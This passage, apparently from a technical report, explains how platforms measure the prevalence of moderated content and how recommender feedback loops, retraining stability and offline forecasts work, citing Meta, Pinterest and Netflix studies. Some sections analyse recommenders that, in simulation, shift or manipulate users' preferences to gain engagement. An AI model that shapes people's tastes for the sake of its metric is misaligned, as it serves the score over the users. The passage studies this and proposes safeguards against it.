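| Q2 2025 | Violent content on Facebook up | Changes made to reduce wrongful removals |
| Q3 2025 | Nudity and violent content up on both apps, bullying up on Facebook | Largely reviewer training and new labelling workflows |
| Q4 2025 | Violent content on Facebook down from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
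| Q4 2025 | Nudity on Instagram up from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Reviewer training and new labelling workflows |
| First half of 2026 | Nudity on Facebook down from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | LLMs that closed gaps in enforcement |
| First half of 2026 | Violent content up by 0.05 percentage points on both apps | World events |

The measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and mid-2026. Meta cited more sharing, fewer removals, stricter labelling, better detection and world events as reasons, but didn't say how much each contributed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether people now see three times as much violence or whether much of the rise comes from stricter labelling. Meta could show how much labelling contributed by having its retrained staff relabel an old sample and publishing the result next to the original figure.

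Short failures can also be hard to see in a quarterly report. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" at the end of 2025. If the bug lasted three days, it would have raised the quarter's total false positives by only about 3%, even though users would have lost twice as many innocent posts as usual on those days.

In March 2026 Meta said its next reports would reflect its use of AI to measure prevalence, and in the next one it credited LLMs with the fall in nudity on Facebook. That explanation may well be right, but the measured rate could also fall if the models that enforce the rules and the models that label the samples miss the same content. Meta could rule this out by publishing how often its AI labels agree with human labels on a random sample.

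### A monitoring routine

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of how to monitor prevalence daily. It describes a system that Pinterest has run for over a year. Each day the system draws a sample that favors items with more views and higher risk scores. To correct for this, it gives less weight to items that were more likely to be drawn, so an item with ten times the usual chance counts a tenth as much. Samples drawn using both views and risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn using views alone.

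The company's enforcement models produce the risk scores, which guide the sampling but never serve as labels. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse at identifying violations. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence interval widened by 63%. When a team's model decays, this design therefore produces less certain estimates rather than a false improvement.

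An LLM labels the sample, and people relabel a random subset to measure the LLM's errors. When violations are rare, false positives matter more than missed violations. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the LLM wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the views it flags are not violations. Pinterest applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence. The harassment model would just meet that threshold, with a false positive rate of 0.05% and a measured prevalence of 0.45%.

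Pinterest's system sends an alert when prevalence shifts over a week by more than chance would explain. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it can typically detect changes of 5–6.5% in the weekly average. Before staff accept a change as real, they label the same items again and send those that most affected the result to policy experts. Pinterest reported these results itself and keeps the actual prevalence levels secret, but outsiders can repeat the simulations.

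A team running the harassment model could build its routine from the following checks. The limits are examples, and each company would have to set its own.

| What to check | How often | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all posts, labelled independently | Daily, combined weekly or monthly | Recall below 70%, or a change in prevalence too large for chance |
| 400 removed posts | Weekly | Precision below 80% |
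| Number of removals and successful appeals, by language | Hourly or daily | A sudden jump or drop |
| Fixed set of posts that policy experts have labelled | Before every change of model, prompt or rule | More errors than the current version makes |

The last check matters more now that companies replace whole models. According to The Decoder, Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation. Dobi and colleagues found that recall differed by more than ten percentage points between individual LLMs on the same labelling task.

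The right response to an alert depends on its cause. If a bug caused a jump in removals, the team should restore the previous version and the removed posts. If violations have become rarer, it should move the threshold. New insults require new training examples or an addition to the prompt, and a changed rule requires new labels. While the team looks for the cause, reviewers should check removals in the affected language or topic before they take effect. The company therefore needs to keep enough reviewers who know the language, which is harder if it has cut most of its reviewers.

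Tracking more measures catches more problems but also raises more false alarms. Xin and colleagues propose updating the model when any one of seven measures passes its limit. The measures cover the overall wording of posts, attacks on identity groups, the model's uncertainty, the risk it assigns and the violations it misses. They are right that averages over all posts can hide a surge of abuse against one small group. But if each measure had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would give a false alarm in about 30% of checks. People should therefore review posts after an alarm before retraining the model.

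To retrain the model, Xin and colleagues chose recent examples that it handled badly. Of these, 60% were violations it was likely to miss, 25% were innocent posts it was likely to flag and 15% were uncertain cases. This raised recall from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from the same source as the training data, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on a different dataset that people had written partly to fool models. The smaller gain is the better guide to what a platform can expect from a routine update. The researchers also had correct labels for every post, whereas a live platform has to find the missed violations first. Retraining only on posts the model has already flagged would leave those violations out of the training data.

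## Modelling the feedback loop between recommender and users

Users can react only to what a recommender shows them, so each version of the ranking model learns from data that the previous version helped to create. A moderation team that retrains its model only on posts the model has flagged has the same problem, because it gets no data on the posts the model missed. The recommender's choices may also change what users like and what creators make, and correcting the data cannot undo those changes.

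### Two loops that can look the same

Training a model on users' reactions can create a feedback loop in the data that preserves the model's errors, even if users never change. Suppose two cooking videos, A and B, would each get a like from 10% of viewers. The platform shows each to 50 people, and by luck A gets 7 likes and B gets 3, so the model estimates 14% for A and 6% for B. From then on the platform shows only A. After another 1,000 views, A's estimate has fallen to about 10%, but that is still above 6%, so the platform never shows B again and the model never corrects its estimate for B.

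A loop in the person starts when the items someone sees change what they like. If A's viewers develop a taste for cooking, the share who like cooking videos may really rise from 10% to 20%, and a model that predicts 20% will be right.

A platform often can't tell from its logs whether a user's taste has changed or the recommender has changed what it shows her. Suppose a user liked 2 of the 10 cooking videos she saw in January and 10 of the 50 she saw in June. Her likes have increased fivefold, but she still likes one in five, so the recommender may just be showing her more cooking videos. If she had liked 20 of the 50, her taste for cooking videos might have grown, or the recommender might have become better at picking the kind she already liked.

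The two loops need different remedies. Showing B to a few hundred randomly chosen viewers would correct the estimate for B. Teams can also adjust logged data to account for what users had a chance to see, but neither method would reverse a change in users' tastes.

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) describes an offline simulation in which recommenders increased the advantage of popular items with each round and made different groups of users look more alike. The effect was stronger for women, who were a minority in the data and had given fewer ratings. The simulation changed users' profiles, the system's record of their tastes, so it is better evidence of how that record changes than of how people's tastes change.

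### The loop as a control system

De Pasquale and colleagues write the user's side of the loop as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t))

Here x(t) is the user's state at step t, such as a taste or an opinion, r(t) is what the recommender shows, and f is the rule that produces the next state. A second equation, y(t) = g(x(t), r(t)), gives the user's reaction, which the platform can record and from which it has to infer x(t). Equations of the same form describe creators and the recommender.

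In one of their user models, a platform recommends content on a single topic. Interest runs from 0 to 1, and a user's interest moves part of the way towards whatever the platform shows her:

x(t+1) = (1 − α) × x(t) + α × r(t)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the content influences a user. The recommender shows the most enthusiastic content (r = 1) to anyone whose interest is above 0.5 and the most hostile content (r = 0) to everyone else. With α = 0.1, the interests of two users who start close together separate quickly.

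| Step | User starting at 0.52 | User starting at 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A smaller α would slow this down, but both users would still end up at the extremes.

The result depends heavily on what the recommender shows. A user at 0.52 gets content at 1, which is far more extreme than she is. If the platform showed her content at 0.52 instead, she would stay there. Users polarise in this model only because the content is always more extreme than they are, so personalisation alone would not move them.

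De Pasquale and colleagues weaken the loop by sometimes showing random content. If a fifth of recommendations are random, a user on the upper side hovers around 0.9 instead of approaching 1, and one on the lower side hovers around 0.1. If half are random, they hover around 0.75 and 0.25. In a simulation of 100 users, more random content reduced both polarisation and engagement. Engagement fell because the model assumes that people engage most with content they agree with. The researchers acknowledge that people also engage with content that enrages them, so a real platform might face a different trade-off.

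Tastes can also seem to shift because the platform's users have been replaced by different ones. In another of their models, 1,000 users belong to two groups of nearly equal size. Each round, members of the first group have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation, and members of the second have a 50% chance. Anyone who doesn't get one leaves, and the replacement is more likely to come from whichever group is larger at the time. On average, the first group shrinks from 49.5% of users to about 11% in 20 rounds. The average taste on the platform would change a lot, even though no individual's taste had changed.

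### When creators leave

Their model of creators has three groups of users and three creators. The table shows how much each group values each creator's work.

| User group | Size | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The recommender gives each user the best match. Creator 1 gets 200 of the 210 recommendations, Creator 2 gets 10 and Creator 3 gets none. A creator's chance of staying depends on its share of recommendations. It is 88% at a share of 12%, 50% at 10%, and about 0.5% at Creator 2's share of just under 5%. Creator 2 therefore almost certainly leaves, and the best remaining option for group 3 is worth 0.2 instead of 0.9. After that the set of creators stops changing, because Creator 1's share is so large that it almost certainly stays. The recommender predicted users' preferences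 perfectly throughout, so better prediction would not have helped.

A platform can keep Creator 2 by guaranteeing a minimum share of recommendations. If the minimum is proportional to how much users value each creator, the platform avoids promoting Creator 3, whose work almost nobody wants. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the loss to other users as modest, but in this example it exceeds the benefit. Giving Creator 2 a 15% share means sending Creator 2's work to about 21 people in group 2, who each lose 0.5 points. Group 2 therefore loses roughly 11 points per round, while group 3 keeps 7 points it would otherwise have lost. A platform that cared only about total satisfaction would let Creator 2 leave. The guarantee can only be justified by fairness to group 3 or by something the example leaves out, such as group 3 leaving as well.

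### When retraining settles

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked what happens when the model itself causes the change. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

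Suppose a user would watch one hour of football a week if the model predicted none. Each hour it predicts leads the platform to show her more football, which adds *e* hours to her viewing. The platform retrains every week to match what she watched, so

next estimate = 1 + *e* × last estimate

| Week | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
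| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 |

With *e* = 0.5, the estimate approaches 2 hours, where the prediction matches her viewing. With *e* = 1.2, it keeps growing. In practice, her viewing would eventually stop growing, but the limit would be her free time rather than her interest in football.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1

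The condition refers to the model's loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to minimise.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε (sensitivity) | The most the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The movement is the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the old data points to produce the new ones. |
| β (smoothness) | The most the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. |
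| γ (strong convexity) | The least curvature the loss can have. A high value means that error rises sharply as the model moves away from its best setting. |

Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.6, less than 8% of the original distance remains after five rounds. In the football example β and γ are equal, so the condition is *e* < 1.

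If the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but it may also diverge or oscillate. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts congestion there and crowd onto it otherwise. If the app retrains on the latest traffic, it will alternate between predicting congestion and predicting a clear road, and be wrong every time. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can quickly become unstable when people's response jumps like this instead of changing gradually.

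According to *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022), the strength of the response, ε, also grows when people can more easily manipulate the data a model relies on, and for a traffic app it is roughly proportional to the number of users. The same model may therefore be stable on a small platform but unstable on a large one.

A large platform can take little direct reassurance from the theorem. It requires a strongly convex loss, which the neural networks that rank modern feeds generally don't have. Perdomo and colleagues show that without strong convexity, retraining can fail to settle however weakly the data respond to the model. The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. But in De Pasquale and colleagues' model, the user's state carries over from one step to the next, so if months of football have changed her tastes, going back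 to the old model will not bring back the old data.

A stable model is also not necessarily the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 60% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point added to the forecast. Retraining settles at a forecast of 62.5%, which matches the coin's actual chance of heads. But a forecast of 66.7% has a slightly lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. By the same logic, a company that chose ranking models purely by their prediction error on live users could favour one that makes its users more predictable.

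### Interests that grow with exposure

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model the loop in the person. The researchers, who worked at Google's DeepMind, use "echo chamber" for a change in a user's interest caused by repeated exposure, and "filter bubble" for the recommender's narrowing of what it shows. In their simplest model, a user's interest in an item that the platform keeps showing follows

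next interest = (1 + *k*) × current interest + *b*

This is the football equation with 1 + *k* in place of *e*, but it now describes the person's interest instead of the model's estimate. Interest settles if *k* is between −2 and 0. If *k* is above 0, interest grows without limit unless it starts exactly at its balancing point.

"Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems" also allows for random changes in a user's interest, and defines two kinds of runaway interest. Interest is strongly degenerate if its distance from where it started grows without limit. It is weakly degenerate if it keeps reaching new extremes but may return in between. Weak degeneracy requires only some chance that interest will rise further when it is high and fall further when it is low. Even interest that usually drifts back to normal could be weakly degenerate, because given unlimited time, a long enough run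 of chance events would carry it past any limit. Strong degeneracy is more worrying, and it requires a steady average drift away from the starting point.

To compare recommenders, Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. Her interest in an item changed slightly each time she clicked on it or passed it over. Her interests became extreme fastest under a recommender that always picked the items whose appeal was changing most quickly, followed by one with exact information about her current interests. They changed more slowly under two recommenders that had to learn her interests by trial and error, and most slowly under random selection. All the recommenders except random selection soon concentrated on the same five items.

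More accurate prediction therefore made this loop worse. Adding a little randomness to the recommender with access to the user's interests sped the loop up, because it uncovered items with a stronger effect on the user. Only larger amounts slowed it down. Steadily adding new items was a more reliable remedy because the system could avoid showing any one item indefinitely. But the two recommenders with access to the user's interests, or to how fast they changed, still produced runaway feedback.

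The simulation's rules guaranteed that interest in any item would drift without limit if the platform showed it often enough, so the simulation can't show that real interests behave this way. Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody observes interests directly, so testing the theory would require a good substitute measure.

*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) describes research at Facebook that makes a milder assumption, that users become slightly keener on recommendations that suit them and slightly less keen on the rest. Even so, without outside intervention, the user's preferences never stop changing. The researchers call this preference amplification. It was stronger when the recommender concentrated on its highest-scoring items and weaker when it chose more randomly.

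This matters for moderation because cutting the prevalence of harmful content across a platform may not protect the people most drawn to it. In the simulations, a user with some initial liking for a harmful category saw more of it over time, even when it made up a small share of all content. Bhagat and colleagues also report an experiment in which a large video recommender demoted videos with borderline nudity for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. Exposure fell, and overall engagement rose by 2%. Their summary gives no sample size or duration. The result suggests that a platform can weaken such a loop without losing engagement, but it doesn't show that the loop had changed anyone's preferences.

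Users may also resist the recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user whose original opinion keeps pulling her back. Suppose her next opinion is 30% her original opinion, 30% her current opinion and 40% the recommendation. If she starts at 0 and always clicks on content at 1, her opinion levels off at about 0.57. If she then stops clicking, it halves at each step, falling back towards 0.

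Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also model users who click less when their opinions have drifted too far. If the recommendations and friends' opinions are far enough from a user's initial opinion, the user's chance of clicking eventually falls to zero. The user's opinion may still drift somewhat, because friends who keep clicking pass on the recommendations' influence. A platform that shows the same content to these users and to the users in Jiang and colleagues' model would get opposite results.

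### Does the loop narrow what people consume?

Several earlier studies reported a "diversity paradox", in which recommenders make each person's consumption more varied while concentrating everyone's combined demand on fewer items. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, tested this in a simulation based on real purchase and listening histories. One dataset covered 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 items, and the other covered 366 Last.fm users and 9,254 artists.

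The simulation covered two years for each of eight recommenders, which were retrained every month. For each choice, a user picked from 20 recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the user chose independently from a mixture of popular, familiar and unknown items. The adoption rate ranged from 0, where users never followed recommendations, to 1, where they always did.

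The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 if nearly all of it goes to a few. At the end of the two years, individual users' consumption was generally more even at higher levels of adoption, slightly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. On Amazon, users' combined demand became more concentrated as adoption increased. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for combined demand was 0.71 at zero adoption and 0.95 at full adoption. On Last.fm, the coefficient for combined demand changed little.

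These results resemble the paradox, but when Barlacchi and colleagues followed each simulation month by month, individual diversity fell at every adoption rate. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity comes from looking only at the end of each simulation, and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

The fall over time in the simulation is weak evidence against recommenders because it also happened when nobody followed recommendations. A likely cause is the rules for independent choice. They drew 40% of a user's options from items she had often chosen before and another 40% from items popular with everyone, so past choices reinforced themselves even without the recommender. The effect of recommendations can be measured by comparing results at different adoption rates, and by that measure individual consumption was mostly more even with recommendations.

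The Gini coefficient is also an odd measure of one person's diversity, because Barlacchi and colleagues calculated it only over items the person had consumed. Someone who plays two artists 50 times each scores 0, which counts as perfectly diverse, while someone who plays one artist 50 times and 50 others once each scores 0.48, despite having heard 51 artists. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute SpectralCF's apparent gain on Last.fm to users dividing their attention differently among familiar items, with no real exploration.

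The evidence on collective concentration is stronger, at least for Amazon. The three recommenders, out of eight, that concentrated demand most sharply as adoption rose also more than doubled the overlap between users' purchases. These three had recommended the smallest share of the catalogue in a test before the simulation began. SpectralCF covered 1.7% of items, or about 25 of the 1,448, and the other two covered 4% and 7%. The remaining five covered between 39% and 71%. Counting how many items each recommender ever shows would have identified the worst cases without simulating two years of feedback. One experiment with eight recommenders can't establish a general rule, but any team could easily make this count before launch.

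### Measuring how strongly people respond

The models show which loops are possible, but a platform has to measure whether its own users respond strongly enough to create one. A team could randomly divide users into two groups, show one group more football for a month, and then choose both groups' feeds by the same rule, without using anything they did during that month. If the first group still watches more football, the extra exposure has probably changed its tastes or habits. If the difference disappears, the extra viewing came from what the platform was showing.

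The team could also estimate *e*. If a random change raises the model's predictions for one group by 0.4 hours a week and that group then watches 0.2 hours more, *e* is about 0.5. Even a good estimate may give a poor forecast, because viewing settles at 1 / (1 − *e*) hours, which changes sharply with small changes in *e* when *e* is close to 1.

| *e* | Hours per week at which viewing settles |
|---|---|
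| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1.00 or more | Never settles |

An error of 0.05 in *e* changes the result only slightly when *e* is about 0.5, but can double it when *e* is 0.9. A loop therefore becomes harder to predict as it gets closer to running away, and a company has to rely more on frequent measurement and small corrections.

An experiment on 1% of users will also miss part of the loop. Creators have little reason to change what they make for so small an audience, and the test group's behaviour will barely affect a ranking model trained on everyone's data. Friends outside the group may also dilute the effect. The response could be much stronger once the platform makes the change for everyone, so a value of *e* well below 1 in a small test does not guarantee that the full system will settle.

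## Forecasting the effect of a ranking change before launch

A team can forecast the effect of changing its ranking formula using records of past recommendations, simulated users, or a test on a random share of real users. Using past records takes the least effort because the company already has them. A test takes the most effort and also gives real people a version that may be worse. In *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, Krauth (2022) imagines researchers who want to know whether more novel recommendations would make people happier. They would have to modify a large software system and risk losing revenue, and they could still measure happiness only indirectly, through signals such as clicks and ratings.

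### Reweighting past recommendations

Suppose the old system showed item A 900 times and got 90 clicks, and showed item B 100 times and got 20 clicks. The average click rate in the log is 110 / 1,000, or 11%. The team is considering a system that would show each item half the time. For that purpose the log has too many records of A and too few of B, so the team weights each record by how much more or less often the new system would produce it:

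estimated click rate = (1 / *n*) × Σ (click × new probability / old probability)

Here *n* is the number of records, and "click" is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise.

| | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 90 | 50 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 100 |

The weighted clicks add up to 150, so the new system should get a click rate of 15%. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because records of rarely shown items count for more.

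The calculation is right only if the old system chose at random which users saw B. Suppose instead that it favoured B's likely fans. Of 500 fans, 80 saw B and 19 clicked. Of the 500 other users, 20 saw B and one clicked. A gets clicks from 10% of each group. The log has the same totals, but a system that showed B to half of each group would get a click rate of only about 12%, because most of the extra viewers would not be fans. The formula gives the correct 12% if the team uses each user's own probability of seeing B (16% for fans and 4% for the others) instead of the overall 10%.

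A platform therefore needs to record these probabilities when it makes each recommendation. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes how Netflix sets aside some traffic for exploration, in which it deliberately varies what members see, and logs the exact probability of each choice. A system that always shows the highest-scoring item gives every other item a probability of zero, so the method cannot use its log.

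### Where reweighting fails

If the old system never showed B, the team has no clicks on B to reweight, and no formula can replace the missing data. If it rarely showed B, the estimate is very noisy. With 10 views of B out of 1,000, for example, each click on B would get a weight of 50, so one extra click would raise the estimate by five percentage points.

Estimates from logged data are noisier for whole feeds than for single items, because the old and new systems are less likely to show the same feed. If the two systems agree half the time at each of ten positions, independently, they produce the same ten items in about one feed in a thousand. Hayashi, Goda and Saito (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Matching Markets*, name large numbers of options and large differences between the two systems among the causes of noisy estimates. Adding a model that predicts users' reactions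 can help, but the standard way of doing this still weights the logged results to match the new system, so some of the noise remains. Teams can also cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it.

Some evidence suggests that the method works in practice. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, used it to estimate how much engagement each curated row of titles adds to Netflix's homepage. Counting plays would overstate a row's value, because members would play something else if the row disappeared. The researchers estimated the engagement a row adds when the system can show it, then multiplied this by the share of visits on which the system can show it. A niche row that adds 4 plays per thousand visits when available, but is available on only a tenth of visits, adds 0.4 plays per thousand visits overall.

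They then compared the estimates with 11 A/B tests in which Netflix had removed rows. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.82). This is a strong result for a method that needs no new experiment, though it comes from the company's own data. Removing a row also leaves most of the page unchanged, whereas a new ranking formula may change all of it. And R², as usually calculated for such comparisons, measures whether larger estimates go with larger effects, so it would be just as high if all the estimates were twice too large.

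Reweighting also assumes that people will react to an item as they did when the system recorded the log. Users who clicked on B when they saw it once a week may tire of it if they see it every day. If the new feed changes users' tastes, forecasts based on their old clicks will be less accurate.

### Correcting the training data

The same weights can correct the data a recommender learns from. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) uses them to counter the feedback loop in which a recommender keeps showing what it happened to show first and never learns what else people like.

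Their correction rests on the idea that past ratings influence the next recommendations only through the model's current estimate of what each user likes. The researchers can therefore work out how likely the model was to recommend each item, and train the next model to minimise

Σ (error on a rating / probability that the previous model recommended that item)

If each rating is weighted by the inverse of its chance of appearing, a rating of a science fiction film that had a 1% chance counts 50 times as much as a rating of a drama that had a 50% chance. On average, the weighted data look like data from a recommender that picked at random, without users having to see random recommendations.

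The correction requires that the system have some chance of recommending each film to each user. Many systems break this condition on purpose, for instance by never recommending the same film to the same person twice. Krauth and colleagues get around this by using data from times when the system could have recommended the film to that user, which works if the user would have rated it the same way at either time. The correction therefore accounts for how recommendations affect which ratings are collected but, in its basic form, assumes that they don't change users' tastes. Krauth and colleagues suggest adding a model of changing tastes but did not test one.

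In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the average squared error on randomly chosen items from 2.00 to 1.82, about 9%. The best earlier correction reduced it to 1.90. The simulated recommender was unusually easy to correct because it was only ten times as likely to pick one of a user's 100 top-ranked items as any other item. On a real platform this ratio can be far larger, which would make the correction's weights vary much more.

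The correction reduced the overlap between different users' recommendations in one simulated environment but increased it in another. In the second environment, training on truly random data also increased the overlap, so the feedback loop had not caused the recommendations to be similar.

### Simulators built by hand

A simulator replaces real users with a program that can react to items no real user has seen and can simulate years of use in an afternoon. Its forecasts depend on the rules its designers wrote for how the simulated users behave.

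*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether re-ranking methods that help less popular items keep working as data accumulate. Each simulated user gets 30 recommendations and picks one at random, regardless of position. The user's rating is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so about one rating in 2,300 is below 3. The recommender then retrains on the new ratings, and the cycle repeats. The results show that the methods can keep working if someone sets their strength appropriately.

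These rules suit that question because they isolate what the recommender does with its own data. They would be useless for forecasting whether users will like a new ranking, because the simulated users like nearly everything and moving an item from 30th place to first has no effect on whether they choose it.

Other simulators let tastes change. Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, builds models on known psychological effects and finds that the models behave differently. Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often, while under hedonic adaptation they get used to a pleasure and enjoy it less. A team forecasting the effect of doubling the football in a feed could therefore get opposite answers from two reasonable models. If the forecast depends on which model the team picks, the team needs data on its own users.

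### Users played by language models

LLMs offer a way to avoid writing the rules by hand. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) describes ContextSim, which creates one simulated user for each real one. An LLM reads part of the person's history and infers an age, an occupation and a personality. The system also invents daily schedules, so a simulated user may look for dinner when tired and short of money. The researchers trained a small LLM to explain real people's choices. This LLM then goes through pages of recommendations, choosing what to click and when to leave.

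ContextSim was tested on 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform. For each test, the simulated users received only information from before it began, and the simulated number of pages visited was compared with the real one. ContextSim's results had a higher rank correlation with the real outcomes than the results of three earlier simulators. Rank correlation measures how well a simulator puts outcomes in the right order, which is enough to pick the better of two versions but not to predict how much better it is.

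The researchers also used simulators to choose settings for a live recommender. The table shows the results after deployment.

| How the team chose the settings | Average viewing ratio | Items liked | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing settings | 0.521 | 5.44 | 3.82 |
| Standard accuracy score on past data | 0.535 | 5.52 | 3.86 |
| SimUSER, an earlier simulator | 0.561 | 5.80 | 4.09 |
| ContextSim | 0.589 | 6.12 | 4.24 |

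*SimUSER* (2025), by two of the same researchers, had already reported that choosing settings by the accuracy score brought almost no gain in deployment. The results are encouraging, but they come from the simulators' own developers and private data, so they need repeating elsewhere.

Most simulations with LLM-played people have had much weaker tests. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed social simulations more widely and found that many studies only test whether the behaviour looks believable. ContextSim's evaluation includes a test like this, in which GPT-4o rated how human the simulated users seemed. Larooij and Törnberg argue that simulations should be accurate enough for their purpose, and that even the most rigorous studies they reviewed had not adequately shown that theirs were. They also warn that LLMs exaggerate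 group stereotypes and may replay events from their training data instead of simulating them.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 LLM simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks in which a user works with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike and rarely frustrated, and they rated the agents more favourably than people did. More capable LLMs were not reliably more realistic. The same faults would matter in simulations of feeds, which the paper did not test. If a heavier weight on replies fills a feed with arguments, some real users will close the app in irritation, but simulated users who rarely get irritated will make the change look safer than it is.

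A simulator can also match users' present behaviour and still forecast badly. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for recommenders built on AI agents, asks whether a simulator matches both real distributions and causal responses. Suppose real users watch 40 minutes a day and would watch 35 under a new ranking. A simulator that gives 40 minutes under both rankings matches current behaviour but misses the five-minute drop. Replaying past A/B tests, as Bougie and colleagues did, is the right check because it tests the response to a change.

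### Forecasting a change in taste

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning from past data how recommendations change people's preferences. A model is trained on sequences of what each user saw and chose. At each step it estimates the user's current preferences and uses an assumed rule to predict a choice from them, and training compares this prediction with the user's actual choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the model predicts what the user would choose from the recommender's first list, adds that choice to the user's history, updates the estimated preferences, and repeats the process with the next list. Running this simulation many times gives a range of possible futures for each user.

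The team then has to decide which changes in preference are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points, which they call safe shifts. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is how the preferences would have developed if the user had received random recommendations. They train the recommender to maximise

value by current preferences + *a* × value by initial preferences + *b* × value by preferences under random recommendations

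Suppose a user initially values cooking videos at 0.8 and football at 0.2. A feed full of football would raise her value for football to 0.9, while random recommendations would have left her at 0.7 for cooking and 0.3 for football. A system that scores only current preferences would turn her into a football fan, because 0.9 is higher than 0.8. If the score also includes her initial preferences and the ones she would have had under random recommendations, with *a* and *b* both equal to 1, football scores 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 and cooking scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3, so the system keeps showing her cooking.

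The researchers tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Both recommenders in the table learned to maximise their score over many steps, using only the learned model of users.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Trained for engagement alone | Trained with the two extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Initial preferences | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.83 | 4.43 |
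| Total | 3.36 | 15.52 |

The extra terms reduced engagement by about 14% and prevented most of the shift. The learned model's forecasts were less accurate for the first recommender, where accuracy mattered most. It forecast a total of 7.17 for that recommender, more than twice the true score, while its forecast of 15.15 for the second was close to the truth. The model still ranked the two correctly, but a company that used such a model to decide whether a single recommender was safe, with no other to compare it with, could be badly misled.

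The experiment was also designed to reward manipulation, because simulated users with certain preferences were more predictable and so easier to engage. Manipulating real users may increase engagement less. Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, so a company could check the model only against what people choose.

People must still choose the reference point and the weights *a* and *b*. Measuring against initial preferences penalises a recommender that helps someone discover jazz, and helps preserve the habit of someone trying to stop watching gambling videos. Random recommendations are not a neutral reference either, because if 40% of a platform's videos are about football, a random feed promotes football. Carroll and colleagues present both references as cautious starting points that will flag some harmless changes. A company could also ask users what they would like to watch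 more of in a year's time and use their answers as the reference.

### What a two-week test can miss

A randomised test measures how users react to the real system, so it avoids the main weaknesses of logs and simulators. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) describes the common practice of screening candidates with estimates from past data, then using an A/B test to make the final decision.

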